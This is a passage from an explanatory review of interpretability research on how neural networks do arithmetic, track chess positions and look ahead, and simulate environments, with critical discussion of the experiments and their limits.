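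There is also a structural reason for the table of last digits. A neuron or feature of this kind fires when a weighted sum of its inputs is positive. If the inputs represent the two numbers separately, the sum for a and b has the form

p(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c,

where u(a) and v(b) are the contributions of the two numbers and c is a constant. It follows that

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4).

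A feature for "the sum is 5" should fire for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the feature also wrongly fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, where it can detect particular pairs, such as 6 and 9, before combining all the pairs that give the same last digit. A researcher who looked only at this step would see a list of memorised cases, even if the network adds perfectly.

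### Adding by rotation

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found something closer to an algorithm in nearly the same models. They studied three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

They began with how the models represent a single number. In GPT-J, the activations for successive numbers rise steadily in one direction and repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in others. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100 and approximated the activations for a number a as a matrix C multiplied by the list

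B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each cosine and sine pair places the numbers around a circle, making a full turn every T numbers. With one such pair and the steadily rising term, the numbers form a helix, like the steps of a spiral staircase.

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. On the dial with a period of 10, 36 is at 6/10 of a turn, or 216 degrees, and 59 is at 324 degrees. The sum is 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. On the dial with a period of 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

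The network could get the answer from the dial with a period of 100 alone, but only if it read that dial to within 1.8 degrees, because neighbouring numbers are 3.6 degrees apart. On the dial with a period of 10, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart. If the network uses that dial for the last digit and the other one for the rough size, it can tolerate errors of almost 18 degrees on both. Claude 3.5 Haiku also combines the last digit with the rough size.

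To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and then inserted activations for the right one. The real activations raised the score of the correct answer by up to 8.34, and the fitted helix, which has only nine terms, raised it by up to 7.21. The gain was 6.13 with a general-purpose nine-dimensional summary and 3.09 with a nine-term polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no useful effect. This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix for addition.

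They also traced the main stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But the researchers could not show how the neurons combine the two helices. They suspected a trigonometric identity such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

and could not isolate this calculation in the model. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama than in the other two models.

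### One network, two descriptions

Both studies analysed GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models have no single algorithm for arithmetic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that they add with one. Much of this disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that fires when the answer ends in 8 can be described as applying a rule about digits or as responding to one position on the dial with a period of 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated the activity of the most important neurons in GPT-J with sums of waves, which preserved about 75% of the performance they got with the real activity.

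But the helix is an incomplete description. It did worse than the general-purpose summary when GPT-J had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve a simple equation. The Anthropic researchers found features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, and these features do not correspond to positions on the dials. Nikankin and colleagues also regard the periodic features as part of a larger mechanism.

The two accounts differ most on how the network gets from the two numbers to their sum, which neither study of GPT-J explains. The network could have a general procedure that multiplies cosines and sines in the same way for all numbers, or a table that recognises each pair of last digits separately. Either would produce the right position on the dial, so probing or editing the finished sum could not distinguish them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least, the results favour a table for the last digit. But as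 with OthelloGPT, a table that a short rule generates may itself be a parallel algorithm.

Mistakes don't settle the question either. Researchers found that Llama 3 8B's wrong answers usually resembled the right ones in their digits but were not close in value. We would expect such errors if the model computes some digits separately, whether it uses dials or tables. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes both heuristic and digit-by-digit accounts and concludes that a unified understanding "remains open".

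### Small networks that switch to an algorithm

The clearest example of a network learning an arithmetic algorithm is a much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, about 3,800 pairs, and went through this set 40,000 times.

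The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the others, so it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

By then the network had learned to add by rotation. For a few whole numbers k, it represents a and b as angles w_k·a and w_k·b, with

w_k = 2πk / 113.

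It combines these into the angle for a + b and gives each possible answer c a score of

score(c) = Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

where α_k is the weight of each term. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. This network mainly used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

It needs several terms because some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one on any single term. For k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, since 8 × 14 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. For k = 35, the same answer has a cosine of −0.99. If all five terms had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and this wrong answer about 1.4.

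The evidence for this algorithm is stronger than the evidence from the language models. Nanda and colleagues found the trigonometric products in the network's neurons and showed how the output weights use them. The formula above explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved performance.

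They also found that the network had learned the algorithm before its accuracy on new pairs jumped. During training, the network first memorised the answers, then gradually strengthened the rotation circuit, and finally removed the memorised answers. Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step, caused the removal. Once the rotation circuit was giving the right answers, the memorised ones no longer reduced the loss enough to offset this shrinking. Grokking did not occur without weight decay or a similar penalty. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and hypothesises that no other kind of circuit matters for the loss on this task.

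*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that different training settings have produced qualitatively different mechanisms. Still, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the trigonometric solution in a network that generates images of the answers, so that solution is not limited to transformers that predict tokens.

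### Why language models might keep their rules

Pythia showed no such switch. One of several possible reasons is a difference in training. The small network saw nearly a third of all possible inputs thousands of times, and after it had memorised them, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) was almost the only thing still changing its parameters. A language model sees most of its text only a few times and never predicts it perfectly, so the loss keeps pushing its parameters in many directions. Weight decay may therefore be less likely to remove rules that work.

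A language model also has better rules than the small network, which began with thousands of memorised answers, each useful for a single pair of numbers. A rule about last digits covers a hundredth of all sums, including sums that the model has never seen. Replacing better rules with a general algorithm improves predictions less, as with the 100 heuristics in the discussion of the disc-dropping game.

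The tasks also differ. In ordinary addition, the last digit of the sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a network can learn that part separately. Addition modulo 113 has no comparable part, because 113 is prime. However we sort the numbers from 0 to 112 into groups, the groups of the two inputs don't always determine the group of the answer, unless there is only one group or every number has its own. Nanda and colleagues repeated their experiment with other moduli, but these were also prime.

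Finally, the small network has only one task, while a language model uses the same parameters for everything it does. This could leave less room for a dedicated adding circuit, but it could also make a general one more useful. Anthropic's feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is active in many contexts besides written sums. For example, it helps the model predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

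These experiments changed too many things at once to show which difference was most important. The network's architecture may also matter. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a network would skip the long memorising phase if its architecture allowed only the trigonometric solution. If so, the switch would depend on both how long a network trains and which other solutions it can represent.

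### The same sums in words and code

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested how widely language models apply their arithmetic rules by giving three Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, Python code and short word problems. Accuracy varied greatly with the format. The 8-billion-parameter model got 75.4% of multiplications right in symbols, 96.9% in code and 65.3% in words.

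Even so, many of the same neurons were important in all three formats. Removing these shared neurons ruined the calculation, while removing equally many random ones had little effect. So the rules seem to be about numbers rather than how a problem is written. But a shared neuron did not always follow the same rule. For addition, 53.9% had exactly the same types of rule in every format, and for the other operations only 20% to 25% did.

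Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers to additions and subtractions written in symbols. They concluded that the model has one circuit for all formats, which sometimes ends up in the wrong state. This is plausible, but they also copied neurons in late layers, where a probe can already decode the answer. This may have inserted the right answer directly, which would correct the error whatever its cause.

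Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a more surprising use of the same mechanism. When asked which month comes six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B converts August to 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14 with periodic features, and converts 14 to February. The network reuses its ordinary addition instead of the more obvious model of the calendar, a dial with twelve positions. Both methods give the same result as long as the network can turn numbers above 12 back into months.

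### Longer numbers and written-out working

In the experiments on GPT-J, Pythia and the Llama models, the answer to a sum was always a single token. This makes it harder to tell a complete set of rules from an algorithm, because a finite list of rules can cover every sum in the range. Using longer numbers, the obvious test, changes the task, because Llama splits them into groups of three digits and writes the leftmost group first. It therefore has to account for a carry before it writes the digits that cause it.

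In an informal experiment in *Rune article companion*, Llama had to continue sequences of 15-digit numbers that increase by one. It did poorly when a carry had to pass through several groups of digits, as from 314582706999999 to 314582707000000. In the best condition, it got 18.75% of these cases right, and its most common mistake was to repeat the previous number. Copying the first nine digits almost always works, because they change only once in a million steps. The experiment is a single person's draft, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the failure is what we would expect from a rule that ignores rare carries.

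Models that split numbers into single digits might learn something closer to column addition. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may not hold for such models. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma 2 9B, which splits numbers this way, must need extra steps to combine the digits.

If a model writes out each digit and carry as it goes, every step needs only one of the 200 entries in the column table, and the written carry becomes part of the input to the next step. The fixed number of layers then limits how much the model can compute in each step, but not how long the numbers can be. Researchers have trained a model with only 10 million parameters to add whole numbers step by step with 100% accuracy. Each step could still rely on partial rules inside the network, such as a table of digit pairs, while the written steps follow a general algorithm. The neuron studies described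 here cannot show whether large models work this way, because they examined only immediate answers from models released in 2024 or earlier.

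## Chess: rule-breaking under adversarial games and signs of look-ahead

A chess player has to know where the pieces are and what would happen if one of them moved. A network could represent the position accurately without being able to work out the consequences of a move, and researchers have studied the two abilities in different networks. Networks trained on game records have to reconstruct the position from the moves, as OthelloGPT does. The network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero receives the position as its input, so researchers have studied whether it represents what will happen next.

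### A board and a rating from game records

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The networks predicted the text of each game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time. The larger network, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. In a sample of 100 of its games, none matched a training game after 20 moves, so it was not replaying memorized games.

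Linear probes classified the contents of each square (empty or one of twelve kinds of piece) with 99.6% accuracy. Probes on an untrained network reached 74.7%, presumably because so many squares are empty. To test whether the network used this representation of the board, Karvonen chose a piece that it was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. The share was low before the edit mostly because the network kept moving the missing piece.

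After the edit, the network treated the deleted piece's square as empty in some of its moves. Only 85.4% of its moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% were legal only if the piece was gone. For example, it sometimes moved a queen onto the square that the deleted pawn had occupied. The edit therefore did more than discourage the network from moving that one piece.

Human games also contain information that random games lack. Strong and weak players choose different moves, so a network can predict the next move better if it estimates the players' skill. A linear probe on the trained network could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network.

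Karvonen then computed a direction for skill, for example by subtracting the average activations in weak players' games from those in strong players' games. Adding it raised the network's win rate only slightly in games from the normal starting position, from 69.6% to 72.3%. In games that began with 20 random moves, the win rate rose from 16.7% to 43.2%, so the network could play these games much better than its ordinary output showed. It may have predicted more weak moves in these games because the random moves resembled those of weak players.

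### Searching for games that end in an illegal move

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested whether an opponent can make chess networks break the rules. They call a network sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves. This standard is weaker than the exact recovery that Vafa and colleagues defined, because a sound network can still rule out some legal moves. It also doesn't need a threshold for deciding which moves a network "accepts".

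Their program plays White against the network and makes only legal moves. At each turn, it tries every legal move a, asks the network for its reply, and chooses

a* = argmax_a max_b P(b | record, a),

where b ranges over Black's illegal replies. Suppose White has three legal moves, and the network's most probable illegal reply has a probability of 0.2% after the first, 3% after the second and 40% after the third. The program plays the third. If the illegal reply is also the network's top choice, the network plays it and the attack has succeeded. Otherwise the game goes on.

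Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks with 86 million parameters each, using six sets of games and four training objectives. One objective was next-token prediction. Another rewarded the network for giving equal probability to every legal option at each step, regardless of which one the player chose. The other two added a board probe to each of these. For each network, they played 1,000 games that started from the first 10 moves of training games.

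The table gives results for a variant of the attack that sums the probabilities of all illegal replies. The second column shows how often the networks trained on next-token prediction made legal moves in ordinary test games.

| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Games with a failure, next-token training | Games with a failure, training on all legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |
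| 2 million random | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 million by chess programs | 99.8% | 64.4% | 98.5% |
| 16 million human (Lichess) | 99.9% | 48.1% | 95.1% |

None of the networks was sound. The attack also worked on 24 networks built on a different transformer design, LLaMA, and these failed more often overall.

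### What the search finds that an average misses

In ordinary games, two of the networks trained on next-token prediction made legal moves at almost the same rate, 99.86% for the one trained on 10 million random games and 99.85% for the one trained on Lichess games. If errors at the first rate were independent, a network making 50 moves per game would break a rule in about 7% of games. Against an attacker, the network trained on random games made an illegal move in almost all games, and the Lichess network in about half. Average accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it weights each position by how often it occurs in ordinary play, whereas the attacker steers the game towards positions the network handles badly.

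The Lichess network's failure rate is low partly because it was tested on familiar positions. When games began with 10 moves from a training game, the original attack beat it about 39% of the time. When they began with random legal moves instead, the rate rose to 67% after 20 moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a network trained on sensible games concentrates on a few good moves, which keeps the game in familiar positions. If so, tests that start from ordinary games overstate how reliably it follows the rules.

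A network failed if it made an illegal move or predicted the end of the game too early. The network trained on 10 million random games predicted the end too early in 50% of its games against the original attack and made an illegal move in another 45%. Predicting an early end can be sensible for a network trained on Lichess games, because 70% of them stopped before the rules required it, usually by resignation.

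Game length also matters. No training game had more than 150 moves, and many networks became unreliable as soon as a game went past that point. The original 24 networks learn a separate vector for each place in the record, and training never adjusted the vectors for later places, so these networks could break down at move 151 even if their internal board had been perfect until then. The failures therefore don't establish Balogh and Jelasity's conclusion that the networks do not use an abstract board independent of the record's length. Some of the LLaMA networks, which encode place in the record differently, did make legal moves beyond the limit.

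A network trained to treat all legal moves alike plays aimlessly, so its games last longer, which probably explains part of the last column of the table. The Lichess version failed in 91% of its games even against random moves, but Balogh and Jelasity attribute failures in only 15% of games to illegal moves and in 2% to a premature end. Most of the other failures probably came after move 150. Game length doesn't explain the results of the original attack on the next-token network trained on 10 million random games, since those games lasted only about 52 moves on average after the opening.

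A single illegal move proves that a network is unsound, but the lack of one in a game is weak evidence of soundness because the program searching for failures looks only one move ahead. A better search might have found a failure in the games that the Lichess network completed without an illegal move.

An illegal move also doesn't show why the network failed. If a network tries to move a piece from an empty square, it has presumably lost track of the board. But the most common errors included moving a real piece that isn't free to move, such as one that shields its own king from attack. The network may have the wrong position for another piece, or it may have an accurate board but an incomplete rule about exposing the king. The strongest adversarial attack caused more of these rule-related errors than the weaker ones. The taxi network often made illegal turns because its position signal was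 weak, even though its map was accurate, but nobody has yet traced the chess errors in this way.

### Does the output depend on the decoded board?

Balogh and Jelasity also trained linear probes to read the board from each network's last layer, and concluded that the decoded board has no causal role in most of the networks. In one test, they chose White's moves to make the decoded board as wrong as possible. These moves made the probe less accurate but caused fewer failures than random moves did (54% versus 67% for the network trained on 10 million random games, and 6% versus 11% for the Lichess network).

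In another test, they trained the network and the probe together. For the network trained on 10 million random games, this raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to almost exactly 100%, yet the original attack still succeeded in 97.6% of games, compared with 97.2% before. When the network made an illegal move during the attack on its probe, the move was usually illegal on the decoded board too. Only 14% of these moves were legal there for the network trained separately from its probe, and 5% for the one trained together with it. (The paper's text describes this ratio the other way round, but its argument only works with this reading.)

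These results show that a network can break the rules even when its last layer encodes the board accurately. They are weaker evidence that the network never uses a board, because it could work out its move from a board in the middle layers and leave an unused copy in the last layer. The network converts the last layer's activations directly into probabilities for the next token, so by then it needs only the move. The transformer that tracked belief states also lost some distinctions between those states by its last layer.

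Karvonen edited the activations between layers, where later layers could still respond to the changed board, and the network's moves changed to match it. His result is better evidence on this question, though it comes from a different network. Repeating his edits on the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's networks would test their conclusion more directly.

### Looking two moves into the future

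Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search program that explores possible continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Without the search program, the network chooses a move in a single pass through its 15 layers. It has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can edit what it represents at one square.

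The researchers looked for positions that are hard to solve by simple rules. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation, and discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Counting both players' moves, the rook's move is the third.

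If Leela works out this continuation, the square h4 should matter for its decision to play the knight to g6. To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position while replacing the activations at one square with those from the changed position.

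They measured the effect in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct first move. At layer 10, replacing the activations at the third move's target square lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's target square, averaged 0.55.

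They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the target square of the third move to that of the first. Deleting this connection lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as the rook. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. Such edits lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles whose solution went beyond the third move, while the same edit to the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to use what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

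A simple probe that compares the activations of two squares at a time identified the third move with 92% accuracy, versus 15% on an untrained network.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. Replacing the activations at the fifth move's square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. A probe identified the seventh move's square more often than a probe on an untrained network did, but its accuracy was low. Cruz thinks this is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

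The effects depended strongly on the kind of puzzle. They were strongest when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves to a different square, as in the knight example. They were weaker when all three moves go to different squares, and weakest when the player's second move goes to the square the opponent has just moved to. The layer-12 head was more important in puzzles that end in checkmate, and another head in the same layer was more active in those that don't.

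Cruz also studied 609 positions where the network gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of the third move in one continuation often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other continuation. This suggests that the network compares continuations, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

### Look-ahead or learned tactical patterns

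Much of this evidence would look the same if the network had only learned many tactical patterns. Suppose it has a detector for sacrificing a knight so that a rook can give checkmate on h4. This detector has to check whether the rook can reach h4 and whether the king can escape. Disrupting the activations at h4 would stop the detector from working, and a probe could learn to associate the pattern with h4. Cruz acknowledges that his experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

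In 83% of the puzzles in the original study, the opponent's reply goes to the square of the first move, compared with 47% in the full collection. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply went to a different square. The differences between types of puzzle favour the pattern account, since a general procedure for trying out moves should work about as well whether or not the opponent captures on the same square.

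But a list of separate patterns would not explain why the same parts of the network work at different look-ahead depths. The layer-12 head responds to the same sequence of squares in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. Similarly, the heads that follow piece movements can apply a rook's moves to whichever square the rook might reach. This is more general than the rule for A4 in Othello, which covers a single line of squares.

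The network most plausibly combines reusable operations for following moves with learned patterns that determine which moves to follow. Nobody has described the full procedure, so we don't know how much each part contributes. Cruz suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules. If only one piece's movement changed, researchers could check whether the network adapts its look-ahead after a little retraining or has to relearn each tactic.

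### Correct solutions that the last layer discards

Even if the network looks ahead, its final move may not follow from that look-ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose at each layer if the later layers contributed nothing. They found many puzzles where Leela ranked the correct move first at some intermediate layer but not in its final output, and called them forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

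A middle layer could choose the right move by luck, or because it ranks checks and captures highly, and these are often the answer to a puzzle. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The square of the third move was again unusually important, and the probe identified that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In some forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead, the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Deleting the layer-12 connection removed it from first place in only 30% of these, so look-ahead contributed to some of the solutions.

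The network usually replaced the winning move with a safer one. In a larger set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones required a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. The researchers edited the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to avoiding the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in the larger set, which is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes.

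Besides restoring solutions the network had already found, the edit led it to solve 34% of the puzzles in the broader set that no layer had solved before. It also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved. Making the network more aggressive helps with puzzles in general, because many of them require an attack.

Leela's training does not reward these mistakes. The network learns to match the moves its search program favours, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its weight on average. They think such positions most likely never occurred in training, so the loss would never have penalised the preference for safety there. In ordinary games, the last layer improves play considerably, raising the network's tournament rating from 1670 to 2268.

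## Learned simulators: useful predictions from unfaithful dynamics

Leela learned to choose moves, so researchers had to search its activations for signs that it predicts what happens next. Engineers build other networks to simulate an environment, so that a program or robot can use the simulation to choose its actions. Researchers often know the environment's true dynamics, so they can measure how far the simulation departs from them.

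### A condition for faithful simulation

Many of these simulators have two parts. An encoder turns observations, such as camera images, into a list of numbers called a latent state, and a dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define when such a simulator is faithful. Let s be the true state, a an action and f(s, a) the true next state. Let r(s) be the latent state that the encoder produces when the environment is in state s, and let f̂ be the learned dynamics. Then for every state and action,

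f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)).

Encoding the true next state must give the same result as applying the learned dynamics to the encoded current state.

For example, suppose a point at position 3 moves one unit to the right at every step, so its state (position, velocity) goes from (3, 1) to (4, 1). If the encoder doubles the position, the latent state should go from (6, 1) to (8, 1). Dynamics that add twice the velocity at each step are faithful. Dynamics that add only 1.9 times the velocity give (7.9, 1), so the latent position is off by 0.1 after one step and by 3 after thirty.

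An encoder that sees a single image can't satisfy the condition, because a point moving left and a point moving right look the same at position 3. Both get the latent state 6, but the next latent state should be 4 if the point is moving left and 8 if it is moving right. An encoder that turns every state into 0 satisfies the equation, since 0 is then always the right prediction. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also require different states to have different latent states.

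This is a stricter standard than the formal definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, which does not cover the effects of actions.

### High rewards from poor predictions

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three systems, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on simple simulated machines. In one of these, CartPole, a cart moves along a rail to swing up an attached pole and keep it balanced. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn the dynamics together with a controller trained to earn a high reward. LeWM learns only to predict latent states, and a separate planner uses its predictions to compare sequences of actions.

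To measure faithfulness, the researchers encoded the start of an episode and applied the learned dynamics repeatedly, without new observations. They compared the result with the encoding of what actually happened. A score of 100% means the two match exactly, and 0% means the prediction is no better than guessing the average latent state every time. The table shows some of the CartPole results. Some versions received the true state as input, and others received one image plus the true velocities at the start of the rollout.

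| System and input | Score after 10 steps | Score after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, image and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, image and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward whether its predictions after 30 steps were fairly accurate or nearly worthless. LeWM predicted far better from images but failed at the task.

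A likely reason is that TD-MPC2 doesn't depend on long predictions. It also learns to estimate the reward a state will eventually lead to, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that these estimates may make up for errors in the dynamics. LeWM relies only on its predictions, and swinging the pole up takes longer than 30 steps. Each system also learned a single task, so the theorems about agents with many long goals don't imply that it needs an accurate model.

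According to the study's abstract, none of the systems solves its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. That is too strong, because LeWM solved CartPole with a score of 99.9% when it received the true state. The use of random actions in the test episodes also complicates the comparison between systems. Half of LeWM's training episodes came from the same random process, but DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from their own attempts at the task, so their low scores may partly reflect unfamiliar motion.

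Much of the difficulty with images comes from velocity. When probes read positions from the latent states, their errors were 0% to 7% of those of a control probe trained on shuffled data, but for velocities they were 3% to 22%. Giving TD-MPC2 the true velocities along with its usual three images raised its score after ten steps from 29.6% to 80.8% but hardly changed its reward. The true velocities did not help DreamerV3.

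LeWM also failed when its input contained all the information it needed. In another experiment, the input was the true state, scrambled by a fixed function that a network could in principle undo exactly. LeWM still solved CartPole after one layer of scrambling but failed after two.

### When a planner relies on its simulator

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested how much accuracy a planner needs by replacing the learned model with the true CartPole simulator and adding random errors to every simulated step. The reward fell as the rollouts became less accurate, although probes could still read the state perfectly. A probe tests the latent state at one moment, so it can't detect wrong dynamics.

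When they instead kept the dynamics exact and added errors to the encoding, the reward could stay high after the rollout score had collapsed. Each plan started from a slightly wrong state, but the simulated steps added no new errors. The planner also executed only the first action of each plan before observing the real environment again, which limits how long a mistake can matter.

How fast an error grows depends on the environment as well as the network. For the moving point, an error in velocity produces a position error that grows in proportion to time. Errors grow faster for a pole balanced upright, because a small error in its angle makes the predicted pole fall faster, which increases the error further. If the error doubled every five steps, it would be 64 times as large after 30 steps.

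*Recovered or Memorized?* (Francisco, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared TD-MPC2 with a simple memoriser on a swinging pendulum. The memoriser finds the recorded observation closest to the current one, copies what happened next, and repeats the process. A predicted path that matches the true one scores 1, and a prediction of no motion scores 0.

With standard settings, TD-MPC2 scored 0.60 over 5 steps and the memoriser scored 0.47. Over 10 steps, they scored 0.58 and 0.28. Over 25 steps, both were worse than predicting no motion, with TD-MPC2 scoring −0.01. Imitating a similar case therefore works almost as well as a learned model over a few steps, and neither works over many. The difference was clearest in between, where TD-MPC2 was significantly better in six of seven settings. The comparison favours TD-MPC2 somewhat, because the memoriser could search only a quarter of the recorded experience.

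Francisco and colleagues also edited TD-MPC2's latent state and compared the resulting change in its predictions with the change in a true simulator. A model whose predictions didn't respond to the edit would have an error of 1. With standard settings, TD-MPC2's average error was 1.00 over 5 steps, 1.61 over 10 and 2.09 over 25, so its predicted response was on average no better than no response over 5 steps, and worse over 10 and 25. However, the edits used states in which the pendulum moved unusually fast and changed only certain directions in the latent state, so the model may represent ordinary motion better than this test suggests.

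### A tiny rule that networks rarely learn exactly

A simulator of a pendulum will always be slightly wrong because the pendulum's state is continuous, but a cellular automaton's state and rule are both exact. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) uses a grid of 8 × 8 cells, each black or white, with opposite edges joined. A cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and how many of its eight neighbours are black. There are two colours and nine possible counts, so a table with 18 entries contains the entire rule. Conway's Game of Life is the best-known rule of this kind.

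There are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 such rules. Guo and Liu trained networks on half of the rules and tested them on the other half. A network received eight frames produced by an unfamiliar rule and had to predict the next eight. In the main test, the first eight frames showed every table entry needed to compute the next eight. A prediction counted as correct only if all 512 cells were right.

A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole grid, predicted 96.3% of cells correctly, but only 18.9% of its predictions were error-free. LifeGPT, a transformer design from earlier research, predicted 99.8% of cells correctly, and 64.2% of its predictions were error-free.

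If errors were independent, a network that gets 96.3% of cells right would get every cell right in only about four predictions in a billion. The convolutional network's errors must therefore be concentrated in some predictions while others are perfect, as we would expect if it learned some table entries and not others. The dynamics also spread mistakes quickly. One wrong cell can affect a 3 × 3 block in the next frame and a 5 × 5 block in the one after that, and four frames later it can affect the whole grid.

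The convolutional network completed 22.6% of predictions for rules it had trained on, only slightly more than for new ones, so the networks had not simply memorised the training rules. When it trained on the Game of Life alone, the convolutional network predicted that rule perfectly, so its difficulty was working out a rule from examples.

To do this, a network has to match what surrounded a cell in one frame with what that cell became in the next. Guo and Liu argue that standard designs can access both but rarely learn to connect them. When they gave a small transformer each cell's surroundings in the previous frame along with the cell itself, it completed 99.9% of predictions for new rules, up from 25.8%. The change added only 704 parameters. A standard transformer with 6.6 million parameters reached 52.7%.

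The way transformers read a grid caused another problem. A transformer receives the cells as one long sequence, in which neighbouring cells on opposite edges of the grid can be far apart. With a common method of encoding positions along this sequence, the small transformer completed 39.1% of predictions for the Game of Life, and 95% of its errors were in the border cells. Encoding each cell's row and column separately raised the completion rate to 100%.

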